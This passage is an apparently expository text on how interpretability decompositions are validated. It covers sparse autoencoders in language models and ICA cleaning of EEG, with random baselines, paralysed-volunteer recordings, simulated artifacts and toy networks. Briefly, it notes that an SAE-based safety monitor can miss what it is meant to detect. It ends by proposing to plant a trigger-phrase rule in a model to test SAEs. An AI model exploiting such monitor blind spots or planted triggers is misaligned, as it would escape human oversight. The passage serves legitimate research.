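The paper's headline comparison for causal editing, 0.73 against 0.72, uses the soft-frozen decoder. The fully frozen decoder scored between about 0.55 and 0.62, depending on the SAE's type and sparsity. Relative to a baseline of 0.5, the frozen decoder in the table kept about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage, and the frozen encoder kept nearly two-thirds.

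The soft-frozen decoder is arguably not random, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each pattern to turn by up to 37 degrees, so training can determine up to 36% of its squared length. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions will typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with any given feature. Turning it by 37 degrees towards that feature raises the cosine to almost 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of the soft-frozen decoder matching an arbitrary feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but an edit doesn't need an exact match. If the rest of the pattern is irrelevant to the output, a cosine of 0.7 gives 70% of the first-order effect. Training can also adjust the encoder freely.

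Tighter limits weaken this objection but don't remove it. The score was 0.712 when the cosine had to stay above 0.9, and 0.681 when it had to stay above 0.95. At 0.95, training can determine only about 10% of a pattern's squared length, so patterns that are mostly random can score nearly as well as fully trained ones. But the small learned part seems to matter a great deal, since completely frozen patterns scored about 0.55.

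Ordinary SAEs may also learn less than expected. Korznikov and colleagues found that one SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training steps, compared with 86% at the end. Most of its decoder directions had barely moved by then. They suspect that much of an SAE's performance comes from small adjustments to a large random dictionary.

Results from other parts of the models are less useful. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. In layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored about 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. All these scores are close to the score of an edit that changes nothing, so they can't show that random patterns work as well as trained ones. Across both models, trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the baselines in 20 of 30 comparisons.

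A RAVEL score of 0.72 is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions, because a dictionary with quite different directions can reach the same score. The comparison does not show that training is useless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

Small differences between scores also deserve caution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran RAVEL five times on one published SAE, and the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.001. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation across newly trained SAEs was about 0.05. Retraining seems to add far more noise than rescoring, and a true difference of 0.05 could easily go undetected with three training runs.

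Some ablation scores fail more seriously. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender, then measures how far ablating gender-related features corrects it. Another, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether ablating features for one category harms that category's classifier more than the others. Chanin found that when the tests ablated 500 features, both scores fell as SAEs trained, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than the finished one. On synthetic data, a perfect decomposition scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

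### Components of an untrained network

Another control is to randomise the network and train the SAE as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They then asked a language model to describe what activated each feature and tested how well the descriptions predicted new activations.

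The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. The test could still detect a complete lack of structure, because scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual representation in the trained network with fresh noise.

Random networks may yield interpretable features because text itself has sparse structure. If the input is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active, multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the patterns from D to WD but leaves z unchanged, so an SAE could recover real structure in the text that the network merely passes along. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. Another is that random networks make their inputs sparser.

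In random networks, the features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, whereas in trained networks they became less tied to individual tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in a trained network.

An untrained model has no useful behaviour to ablate, so this is not a causal test. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by an overlapping group, comes closer to one by measuring how strongly each feature entering part of a network affects each feature leaving it. These effects were concentrated in fewer pairs of features in trained networks than in random networks. This was true for ordinary SAEs and for a new kind trained to concentrate the effects, although the difference was larger for the new kind. This measure of what a network computes therefore distinguished trained from random networks, which descriptions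 of their activity often failed to do.

### Fitting the same data again

A rival decomposition can come from running the same method again. In *Variability of ICA decomposition may impact EEG signals*, Pontifex, Gwizdala and colleagues (2017) removed blinks from the recordings of 32 young adults 30 times with each of three ICA algorithms. The recordings stayed the same, so any variation in the cleaned signal came from the fit. They measured the spread of the P3 brain response by its interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results.

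| Algorithm | Average spread of the P3 | Average reduction in blinks |
|---|---|---|
| FastICA | 0.66 µV | 69% |
| Infomax | 0.05 µV | 82% |
| SOBI | 0 µV | 69% |

FastICA's spread was larger at the front of the head, at 0.91 µV. By default, it finds components one at a time, and the order in which it finds them can affect the rest. Finding them in parallel reduced the spread by about 80%.

Starting every run from the same point eliminated the remaining variation, but Pontifex and colleagues warn that this only hides it. Other starting points might have given equally good or better answers. SOBI has no random steps, so it always gives the same answer, but it removed less of the blinks than infomax did.

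The variation matters most for conclusions about individuals. If FastICA's errors were independent between people, averaging over 32 people would reduce a spread of 0.66 µV to about 0.12 µV. The leakage that Bailey and colleagues found in eye components was a bigger problem for group averages because it shifted many people's results in the same direction. Repeating ICA will not reveal an error that occurs in every run.

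SAEs vary much more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than older SAEs that penalise the sum of feature values. This is hard to reconcile with TopK's success on synthetic data, because a method that reliably finds one true set of features should find the same set each time.

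An overlap of thirty per cent is still far more than chance would produce between random directions in thousands of dimensions. A feature that appears in only one SAE may also be genuine, since each SAE might recover a different part of a larger set or divide the same signal differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. A feature's importance under ablation may therefore depend on which other features formed in the same training run. Repeating the ablation on the closest matching feature or group of features in a second SAE would show whether the result holds.

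### Making rival edits equally strong

A comparison between rival edits is fair only if they are equally strong, and strength can be defined in more than one way. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of definition can change the result even when both edits use the same features of the same SAE.

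Their rival decompositions differ only in the values they assign to those features. The SAE's encoder produced one set of values, or code. For the other, the researchers searched for non-negative values that reconstructed the activations at least as well, using only features the encoder had already activated.

They then tested a fixed group of 12 features in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that required "is" or "are". They took the difference in the group's contribution between a singular and a plural sentence, and added it to one sentence to push the model towards the other's verb. Before comparing the codes, they rescaled the second code's edit to match the first's, either in total length or in how much it changed the model's next-token probabilities.

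On 304 new inputs, the encoder's edit switched the model to the other verb 175 times. When the edits were matched by length, the second code's edit missed 11 of these switches and added one on another input, and the two edits' effects differed by an average of 0.181 logits. When they were matched by change in probabilities, the two edits agreed on every input, and the average difference was 0.021 logits.

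Neither method is always better. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement (0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for matching probabilities and 0.085 for matching total length). Matching probabilities also uses the model's output on the input being tested, which makes close agreement less surprising. Zhang and colleagues therefore use it to diagnose remaining differences, without assuming that the encoder's edit is correct.

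Comparisons with random directions also depend on whether edits are matched by length or by change in output. Random edits usually have little effect for their length, so an SAE feature can easily outperform them when length is matched. Matching the change in output removes that advantage, but the random edit may then need to be so long that it pushes the model's activations far off-manifold. Researchers can report both comparisons. When the overall change in output is equal, they can also measure how much of it went to the intended answer, which neither kind of matching determines in advance.

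### Simple methods that steer better

Rivals need not be random. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, found that SAE features steered worse than even simple methods, such as prompting and steering along the difference between average activations on text with and without a concept.

Later work attributed much of the poor result to the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the tokens its decoder direction most favours. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the effect of steering it. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even if they looked relevant to the concept. A feature's label usually comes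 from the text that activates it, so a convincing label is a poor guide to the effect of steering it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label SAE features. Their SAEs came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. They call this a partial rebuttal. They also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, although sparsity is the main reason for expecting SAE features to match a model's own features.

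*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour was not the best strategy for steering. Features whose directions closely resembled that of a probe (a classifier trained to detect the behaviour) tended to steer about equally well. This suggests that a feature may steer well because it lies near a useful direction that researchers could have found without an SAE.

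AxBench's result is a good reason to choose another method for control, but it is weak evidence about mechanisms, since a prompt can outperform even a feature the model uses. The improved results are similarly limited as evidence because they are partly due to the selection procedure. To measure how much the SAE's own directions contribute, researchers could apply the same selection to an SAE with a frozen random decoder.

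## Tests in which the true source is known or separately controlled

Comparing a decomposition with alternatives can show that a test is too easy, but researchers need independent knowledge of the true source to judge which decomposition is right. They can switch a source off with a drug, add a simulated one, or build a network whose connections they can read. These sources are defined without the fitting algorithm, so researchers can measure how far a component departs from the true source.

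### Recordings from paralysed volunteers

Muscles in the face, scalp and neck stay slightly tense even when a person sits still, and EEG electrodes pick up their activity. Between 2006 and 2008, researchers at Flinders University in Australia recorded EEG from six awake volunteers before and after paralysing them with the drug cisatracurium. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A machine ventilated the volunteers through an airway mask in the throat, and an inflated cuff kept the drug out of one forearm so they could signal with that hand for up to 18 minutes. Ten people had volunteered, but four could not tolerate the mask while awake.

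The paralysed recordings contain brain activity but no muscle activity, whatever method is used to decompose them. Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic determination of EMG-contaminated components and validation of independent component analysis*, used them to test ICA and to find a rule for recognising muscle components. The rule uses the slope of a component's power against frequency, on logarithmic scales. The power of brain activity falls as frequency rises, whereas the power of muscle activity falls less or increases. Janani (2019), in *Quantitating tonic muscle activity in head and neck for artefact removal*, reports that no component from the paralysed recordings had a slope above −0.31, the slope at which power halves with each tenfold rise in frequency. A component with a higher slope therefore probably contains some muscle activity, and the analyst deletes it.

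Fitzgibbon and colleagues found that this cleaning reduced muscle contamination at frequencies up to about 50 Hz. Familiar brain responses, such as the stronger alpha rhythm (8 to 13 Hz) when people close their eyes, survived, and some became clearer. The automatic rule left about as much contamination as choosing components by hand.

Considerable contamination remained, however. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) divided the power in each cleaned recording by the power in the same person's paralysed recording. Janani made a similar comparison at higher frequencies.

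| Measure | Before cleaning | After ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency above which power exceeds the paralysed level | About 20 Hz | About 40 Hz over much of the central scalp |
| Beta activity (13–30 Hz) | About twice the paralysed level, and more towards the edges of the scalp | Close to the paralysed level at nearly all sites |
| Gamma activity (30–100 Hz) | Heavily contaminated | Still heavily contaminated |
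| Power at 102–198 Hz near the temples | About 300 times the paralysed level | About 30 times the paralysed level |

The last row shows that a large improvement can still leave a signal that is mostly artifact. If the brain contributes 1 unit of power, cleaning lowers the total from 300 units to 30. This removes about 90% of the muscle power, but 29 of the remaining 30 units still come from muscle.

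The visual gamma activity that Hipp and Siegel studied fell in the heavily contaminated range. The paralysis data suggest that much muscle activity may have remained after they cleaned their recordings. If participants tensed slightly when the moving bars appeared, that muscle activity could have added to the apparent gamma response.

Janani examined the slopes of all the components to explain the incomplete cleaning. If ICA had separated muscle from brain, they should have formed two groups, but they formed one broad group, which suggests that most components were mixtures. Some muscle activity therefore remains unless the mixtures are deleted, which also removes some brain activity. All three ICA algorithms that Janani tested reduced muscle power significantly, but it stayed significantly above the paralysed level.

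Even a perfect match in power would not prove that the cleaning was correct, because the researchers made the two recordings at different times and cannot compare them moment by moment. If the brain contributes 10 units of power, and cleaning removes 4 of them but leaves 4 units from muscle, the total is still 10. Paralysis may also change the brain's state. Alpha power at the back of the head differed between the two conditions, and Pope and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have become more relaxed. The volunteers also rested their heads on a reclining chair, so people who hold their heads up may produce more contamination from neck muscles.

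### Combining ICA with the surface Laplacian

The surface Laplacian estimates the current flowing through the scalp at each electrode by comparing its voltage with its neighbours' voltages. If a distant muscle adds 10 µV to an electrode and all its neighbours, the comparison cancels that 10 µV. According to *Surface Laplacian of scalp electrical signals and independent component analysis* (2015), applying ICA and then the Laplacian strongly suppressed muscle contamination at every site and frequency, judged against recordings made during paralysis. The alpha rhythm and the brain's responses to sounds and flashing lights remained detectable.

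ICA accounted for only part of the reduction in muscle contamination. Pope and colleagues found that the Laplacian alone left little or no contamination over the central scalp, even at 100 Hz. ICA helped mainly at electrodes near the sides and back of the head, which lie directly over muscles.

The Laplacian also cancels brain activity that reaches neighbouring electrodes equally. Hipp and Siegel describe it as altering the sensors. The combined method can therefore give a measurement nearly free of muscle activity without recovering the brain's sources.

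### Varying muscle and brain activity separately

Halder and colleagues used the paralysis recordings to test whether common EEG measures of awareness track awareness. Researchers often validate such measures by comparing awake people with anaesthetised people, but anaesthetised people also have less muscle activity. The Flinders volunteers had received a sedative while still paralysed, so Halder and colleagues could compare three conditions.

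One of the measures was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is high when a signal has few repeating patterns. A classifier using it distinguished ordinary wakefulness from sedation with paralysis almost perfectly. But on recordings of people who were awake but paralysed, it labelled none of the five-second segments as aware, while a classifier using alpha power labelled 93% of them correctly.

The sample was too small to estimate the rates precisely. The 95% interval is 0% to 39% for the complexity measure and 44% to 97% for alpha power. But complexity fell when the volunteers were paralysed while still awake. A component that distinguishes wakefulness from sedation could mislead researchers in the same way, because the usual comparison changes two sources at once.

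Paralysis removes all muscle activity but is rarely practical. McMenamin, Shackman and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of ICA-based myogenic artifact correction for scalp and source-localized EEG*, instead varied muscle and brain activity independently in 17 people. This design tests whether cleaning removes the difference caused by muscle tension and whether it preserves the difference caused by the change in brain activity.

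A cleaning method can be scored on how much brain power it keeps and how much muscle power it removes. In an invented example, brain power is 4 when people close their eyes and 2 when they open them, and muscles add 1 when relaxed and 9 when tense. The method keeps three quarters of the brain power and removes four fifths of the muscle power.

| Condition | Before cleaning | Ideal cleaning | Actual cleaning |
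|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes closed, muscles relaxed | 5 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Eyes open, muscles relaxed | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Eyes closed, muscles tense | 13 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Eyes open, muscles tense | 11 | 2 | 3.3 |

The effect of closing the eyes falls from 2 to 1.5, so the method has removed some of the brain signal. The effect of tensing the muscles falls from 8 to 1.6, so some muscle activity remains. A researcher who compared only relaxed people with their eyes open and closed would see the lost brain signal but could miss the muscle activity.

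McMenamin and colleagues compared several rules for deciding which components to reject. The rules removed between a third and three-quarters of the variance in the EEG. Some performed adequately on the scalp recordings, where ICA did better than earlier methods based on regression. However, the cleaned data had low validity for estimating where in the brain the signal arose, probably because ICA had not fully separated muscle activity from brain activity.

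### Adding an artifact to a clean response

When researchers add a simulated artifact to a clean recording, they know what the correct cleaned recording is at every moment. In *Measuring the accuracy of ICA-based artifact removal from TMS-evoked potentials*, Atti, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024) started with one woman's responses to 1,000 magnetic pulses over the motor cortex. They took the signal from 100 to 300 milliseconds after each pulse, when the sharp artifacts had ended, and treated it as clean. They then added a brief simulated wave with the scalp pattern of a real artifact.

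After running ICA, they deleted the component that correlated best with the wave they had added. An ordinary analyst could not choose so reliably, because the true artifact would be unknown. Any error in this experiment therefore came from how ICA separated the signals, with no help from mislabelling. Atti and colleagues measured it as

relative error = ‖Y − Ŷ‖ / ‖Y‖

where Y is the original clean recording, Ŷ is the cleaned one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared values.

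When the artifact was nearly identical on every trial, the error was above 60%. ICA had removed most of the brain response along with the artifact, and in one example the cleaned signal was almost flat at the artifact's peak. The error fell below 20% if either the artifact's phase varied enough between trials or its peak moved around within a window of at least 40 milliseconds.

A small example shows why repetition causes the problem. Suppose the brain signal at three successive moments is 1, 3 and 1, and the artifact is 0, 4 and 0. They rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1, and ICA cannot represent them as two uncorrelated components. Repeating the same trial a thousand times does not change the correlation. But if the artifact peaks equally often at each of the three moments, its average covariance with the brain signal is zero, and ICA may be able to separate them.

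The experiment confirmed that more data do not solve this problem. When the artifact was repeatable, increasing the number of trials from 50 to 1,000 left the error almost unchanged, whereas the extra trials reduced the error from about 10% to 5% when the artifact was variable.

These results strengthen the worry that Oostra and colleagues' second round of ICA removed part of the brain's response to the magnetic pulse. The simulation cannot show how much that round removed, because the amount depends on how variable the real artifacts were.

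Atti and colleagues estimate the risk from the proportion of a component's power that does not repeat from trial to trial. In the simulations, cleaning was more accurate when this proportion was high. An analyst can calculate the proportion for a real recording without knowing the true brain response, but its relationship with error was measured in one participant, with one simulated artifact at a time.

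### A small network with known features

In artificial networks, researchers can know both the true features and what the network does with them. The synthetic activations that Korznikov and colleagues used had known features, but no later layers whose behaviour an intervention could change. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small network that has both parts. It compresses 32 input values into 8 hidden numbers and then tries to reproduce the inputs:

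h = Wx
x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the inputs, h holds the hidden values, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each input was zero 95% of the time. Training gave some inputs more weight than others, and the network learned to represent the 22 with the most weight and drop the other 10. Each input's true direction in the hidden layer is its column of W.

Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the hidden numbers and matched each of the 22 inputs to the most closely aligned decoder direction. Bal then tested whether ablating or steering the matched SAE feature changed the right output. The audit compared a good SAE, which allowed 4 active features, with a poor one, which allowed 13. Bal later repeated the audit with settings that made the calculations reproducible.

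| Measure | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average reconstruction loss in earlier training runs | 0.0106 | 0.0003 |
| First audit: matched features that never fired for their input | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Repeat: inputs with a close match (cosine of at least 0.90) | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Repeat: close matches that never fired for their input | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Repeat: median ratio of the intended ablation effect to the average effect on other outputs | 134 | 68 |

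The poor SAE reconstructed the hidden numbers about 34 times more accurately, so someone who checked only reconstruction would have missed its failure.

In the summary, Bal describes the 17 silent features in the poor SAE as matches that passed the 0.90 threshold, but in the detailed results Bal identifies only one that did, with a cosine of 0.92. The other 16 give little evidence that close matches can fail, because most of them may never have been close. The repeat gives a fairer figure of 3 in 18, or 17%. The count also depends on rounding, as the same procedure gave 4 in 19 on a different computer system because one feature was on the edge of being selected.

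Still, both silent matches in the repeat's good SAE had cosines above 0.999, even though neither SAE feature fired once in 500 samples containing its input. A researcher could have found the problem without an intervention by checking whether each feature fired.

### How a feature can steer but never fire

Most of these puzzling cases come from pairs of inputs that share one direction in the hidden layer. The network can represent one input as a positive value along that direction and the other as a negative value. This saves space and works well as long as the two inputs are rarely active together.

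Suppose a network has inputs p and q and a hidden number h = p − q. It reproduces p as ReLU(h) and q as ReLU(−h). An SAE feature with the pattern +1 has activation z = ReLU(h).

| Inputs | Hidden number h | SAE feature z | Outputs for p and q | Outputs after ablating the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 3, q = 0 | 3 | 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| p = 0, q = 3 | −3 | 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| p = 0, q = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

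The feature matches p well. A method that ignores the sign of the match will also assign it to q, because q's true direction is −1, opposite the feature's pattern. Ablating the feature never changes the output for q, since the feature is inactive whenever q is active. But if neither input is active, adding −3 times the pattern makes h equal −3 and the network outputs q = 3, so the feature steers q perfectly.

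This steering sets the feature to a negative value, which ReLU never allows it to take naturally. Yet the resulting hidden number, −3, is an ordinary state that the network produces whenever q is 3. In Makelov and colleagues' example, by contrast, the value along the patched direction was natural but the overall state was not. Researchers therefore have to check the component's value and the whole state separately.

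Bal found the same arrangement in the trained network. The true directions for inputs 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and both matched the same feature in the good SAE. That feature fired on every sample containing input 1 and on none containing input 8. Steering it in the negative direction raised the output for input 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

All five silent matches in the repeat were of this kind. They involved only three different pairs of inputs, because two pairs appeared in both SAEs. Bal's conclusion that better SAE training cannot remove the problem may be too strong, because an SAE could learn a second feature with the pattern −1, which would fire for q. Bal's method kept only the closest match regardless of sign, so it could have chosen the opposite-facing feature even if a correctly facing one was almost as close. Matching with the sign included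 would show whether the SAEs had learned a correctly facing feature.

Steering in this example correctly shows that the network uses this direction to produce q, but it does not show that the SAE feature detects q. A safety monitor that relied on the feature to report q would always miss it. Danilov and colleagues found features whose positive and negative steering had opposite effects on a language model's text. A shared direction is one possible explanation, and a researcher could test it by looking for natural inputs that push the activations the other way.

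Bal also tried the audit on GPT-2, at one layer, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and law. The true directions were unknown, so Bal estimated each from eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a match, and for 1 of them the matching feature never fired. The 95% interval for a rate of 1 in 7 runs from less than 1% to about 58%, so the result gives almost no information about how common silent matches are. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, which may reflect a fault in the SAE or poor estimates of the concepts' directions.

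### Lesions in a microprocessor

A researcher can intervene on a real part and still misunderstand what it does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying common neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the correct explanation.

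Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others.

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations that any program may use. None is specific to *Donkey Kong*, though an experimenter might call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" if only that game needs it. If only one of the three games adds numbers in a particular way, damaging a part of the adding circuit will stop that game and leave the other two running. A fourth game that adds in the same way would stop too.

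The error here comes from describing a part by the behaviour that happened to fail, not from a bad decomposition, since the transistors were true parts of the system. A researcher who ablated a language-model feature on only three tasks could make the same mistake. Testing more programs would help, but testing individual operations, such as adding two numbers, would identify the part's job more directly.

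Jonas and Kording also decomposed the chip's activity with non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses data as sums of components that cannot be negative. Some components followed known signals, including the clock that synchronises the chip's operations, but they revealed little about how the chip computes. A designed chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain, which has more redundancy and learns from experience. The comparison is most useful as a check on the methods' claims, because if a type of explanation is wrong for a fully known system, we should not trust it in another system merely because that system is unfamiliar.

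### Recurrent networks with known connections

Recurrent networks resemble neural recordings more closely, because their units feed activity back to one another over time. Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, trained such networks on a decision task in which a cue indicated which of two features of a stimulus mattered. They then fitted a much smaller circuit to the network's activity, with a few components that influence one another:

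y ≈ Qx

Here y is the activity of the network's units, x holds the values of the circuit's components, and each column of Q is one component's pattern across those units. The fitted circuit suggested that components representing the cue inhibit the response to the irrelevant feature.

Because they had access to the whole network, Langdon and Engel could test the proposed connections as well as the components. To change the connection from component j to component i by δ, they could change the weight from unit b to unit a by

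ΔWₐᵦ = δ Qₐᵢ Qᵦⱼ

This spreads one change in the small circuit across many connections in the large network. The network's decisions changed as the small circuit predicted. The test is demanding because the researchers had fitted the circuit to activity from the intact network, and the altered connections could have had quite different effects.

Langdon and Engel also found a suppressed response to the irrelevant feature in recordings from monkeys doing the same task. That similarity makes the mechanism plausible in the brain. But nobody changed the corresponding connections in the monkeys, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial network.

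Most brain recordings also miss the great majority of neurons. William Qian and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They simulated networks with known connections, recorded only some of the units, and trained a second network to reproduce the recordings. The second network could match the recorded activity and still work differently. In some cases, it contained an attractor, a set of states that activity settles into, although the original network had none.

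A two-unit example shows how missing units can mislead a fitted model. Suppose an unrecorded unit h keeps 99% of its activity at each time step, and a recorded unit y simply copies h one step later:

hₜ = 0.99hₜ₋₁
yₜ = hₜ₋₁

The recorded activity then follows yₜ = 0.99yₜ₋₁ exactly. An analyst who fits a model to y alone will conclude that y sustains itself, although y has no memory. More recordings of y would fit the wrong model just as well.

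Stimulating y exposes the mistake. The fitted model predicts that 99% of the added activity will remain after one step, but in the true system all of it disappears. The light pulses in Vinograd and colleagues' mouse experiment were informative for the same reason.

The pulses do not rule out every effect of unrecorded neurons. If the stimulated cells excite unrecorded cells that excite them in return, the activity will persist even though the recorded cells could not sustain it alone. The experiment is evidence for a local circuit that sustains activity, but it does not show how much of that circuit the researchers recorded.

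### From known sources to unknown ones

A known source is usually simpler than the one researchers want to find. Atti and colleagues added a single artifact with a fixed scalp pattern, then used the true answer to choose which component to delete. ICA failed even under these favourable conditions when the artifact was repeatable, so real recordings with repeatable artifacts will probably be at least as difficult. ICA's success with variable artifacts is weaker evidence about real recordings, which may contain several artifacts whose patterns change over time.

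A failure found in one system will occur in another only if its cause is also present there. Bal's silent features depended on pairs of inputs that shared a direction. A language model has far more dimensions and may have fewer exact opposites, or may arrange its features differently. Researchers would need to look for such pairs in a language model before assuming it has the same problem.

In Bal's audit, silent matches in the poor SAE fell from 17 of 22 close matches to 3 of 18 when both the trained weights and the counting method changed, so no single percentage from the toy network could sensibly serve as an error rate for SAEs. The explanation in terms of opposite-facing inputs is more useful because researchers can use it to decide what to measure elsewhere.

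Some checks that work on known sources can also be used when the source is unknown. An EEG analyst can calculate how much a component varies between trials, and an SAE researcher can check whether a feature fires when its supposed concept is present. The cut-off values may transfer less well. Janani set the muscle threshold using recordings from six people and applied it to 93 others, but had no muscle-free recordings from the larger group to test it against.

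Researchers can narrow the gap by planting a known source in the system they want to study, much as Atti and colleagues did with EEG. They could train a language model to follow a simple rule, such as giving a particular answer when a certain phrase appears, and fit an SAE without using any information about the rule. They could then check whether ablation and installation identify the rule. A planted rule may be easier to find than one the model learned by itself, so they would also need to vary how strongly the rule affects the answer and how many parts of the model carry it.
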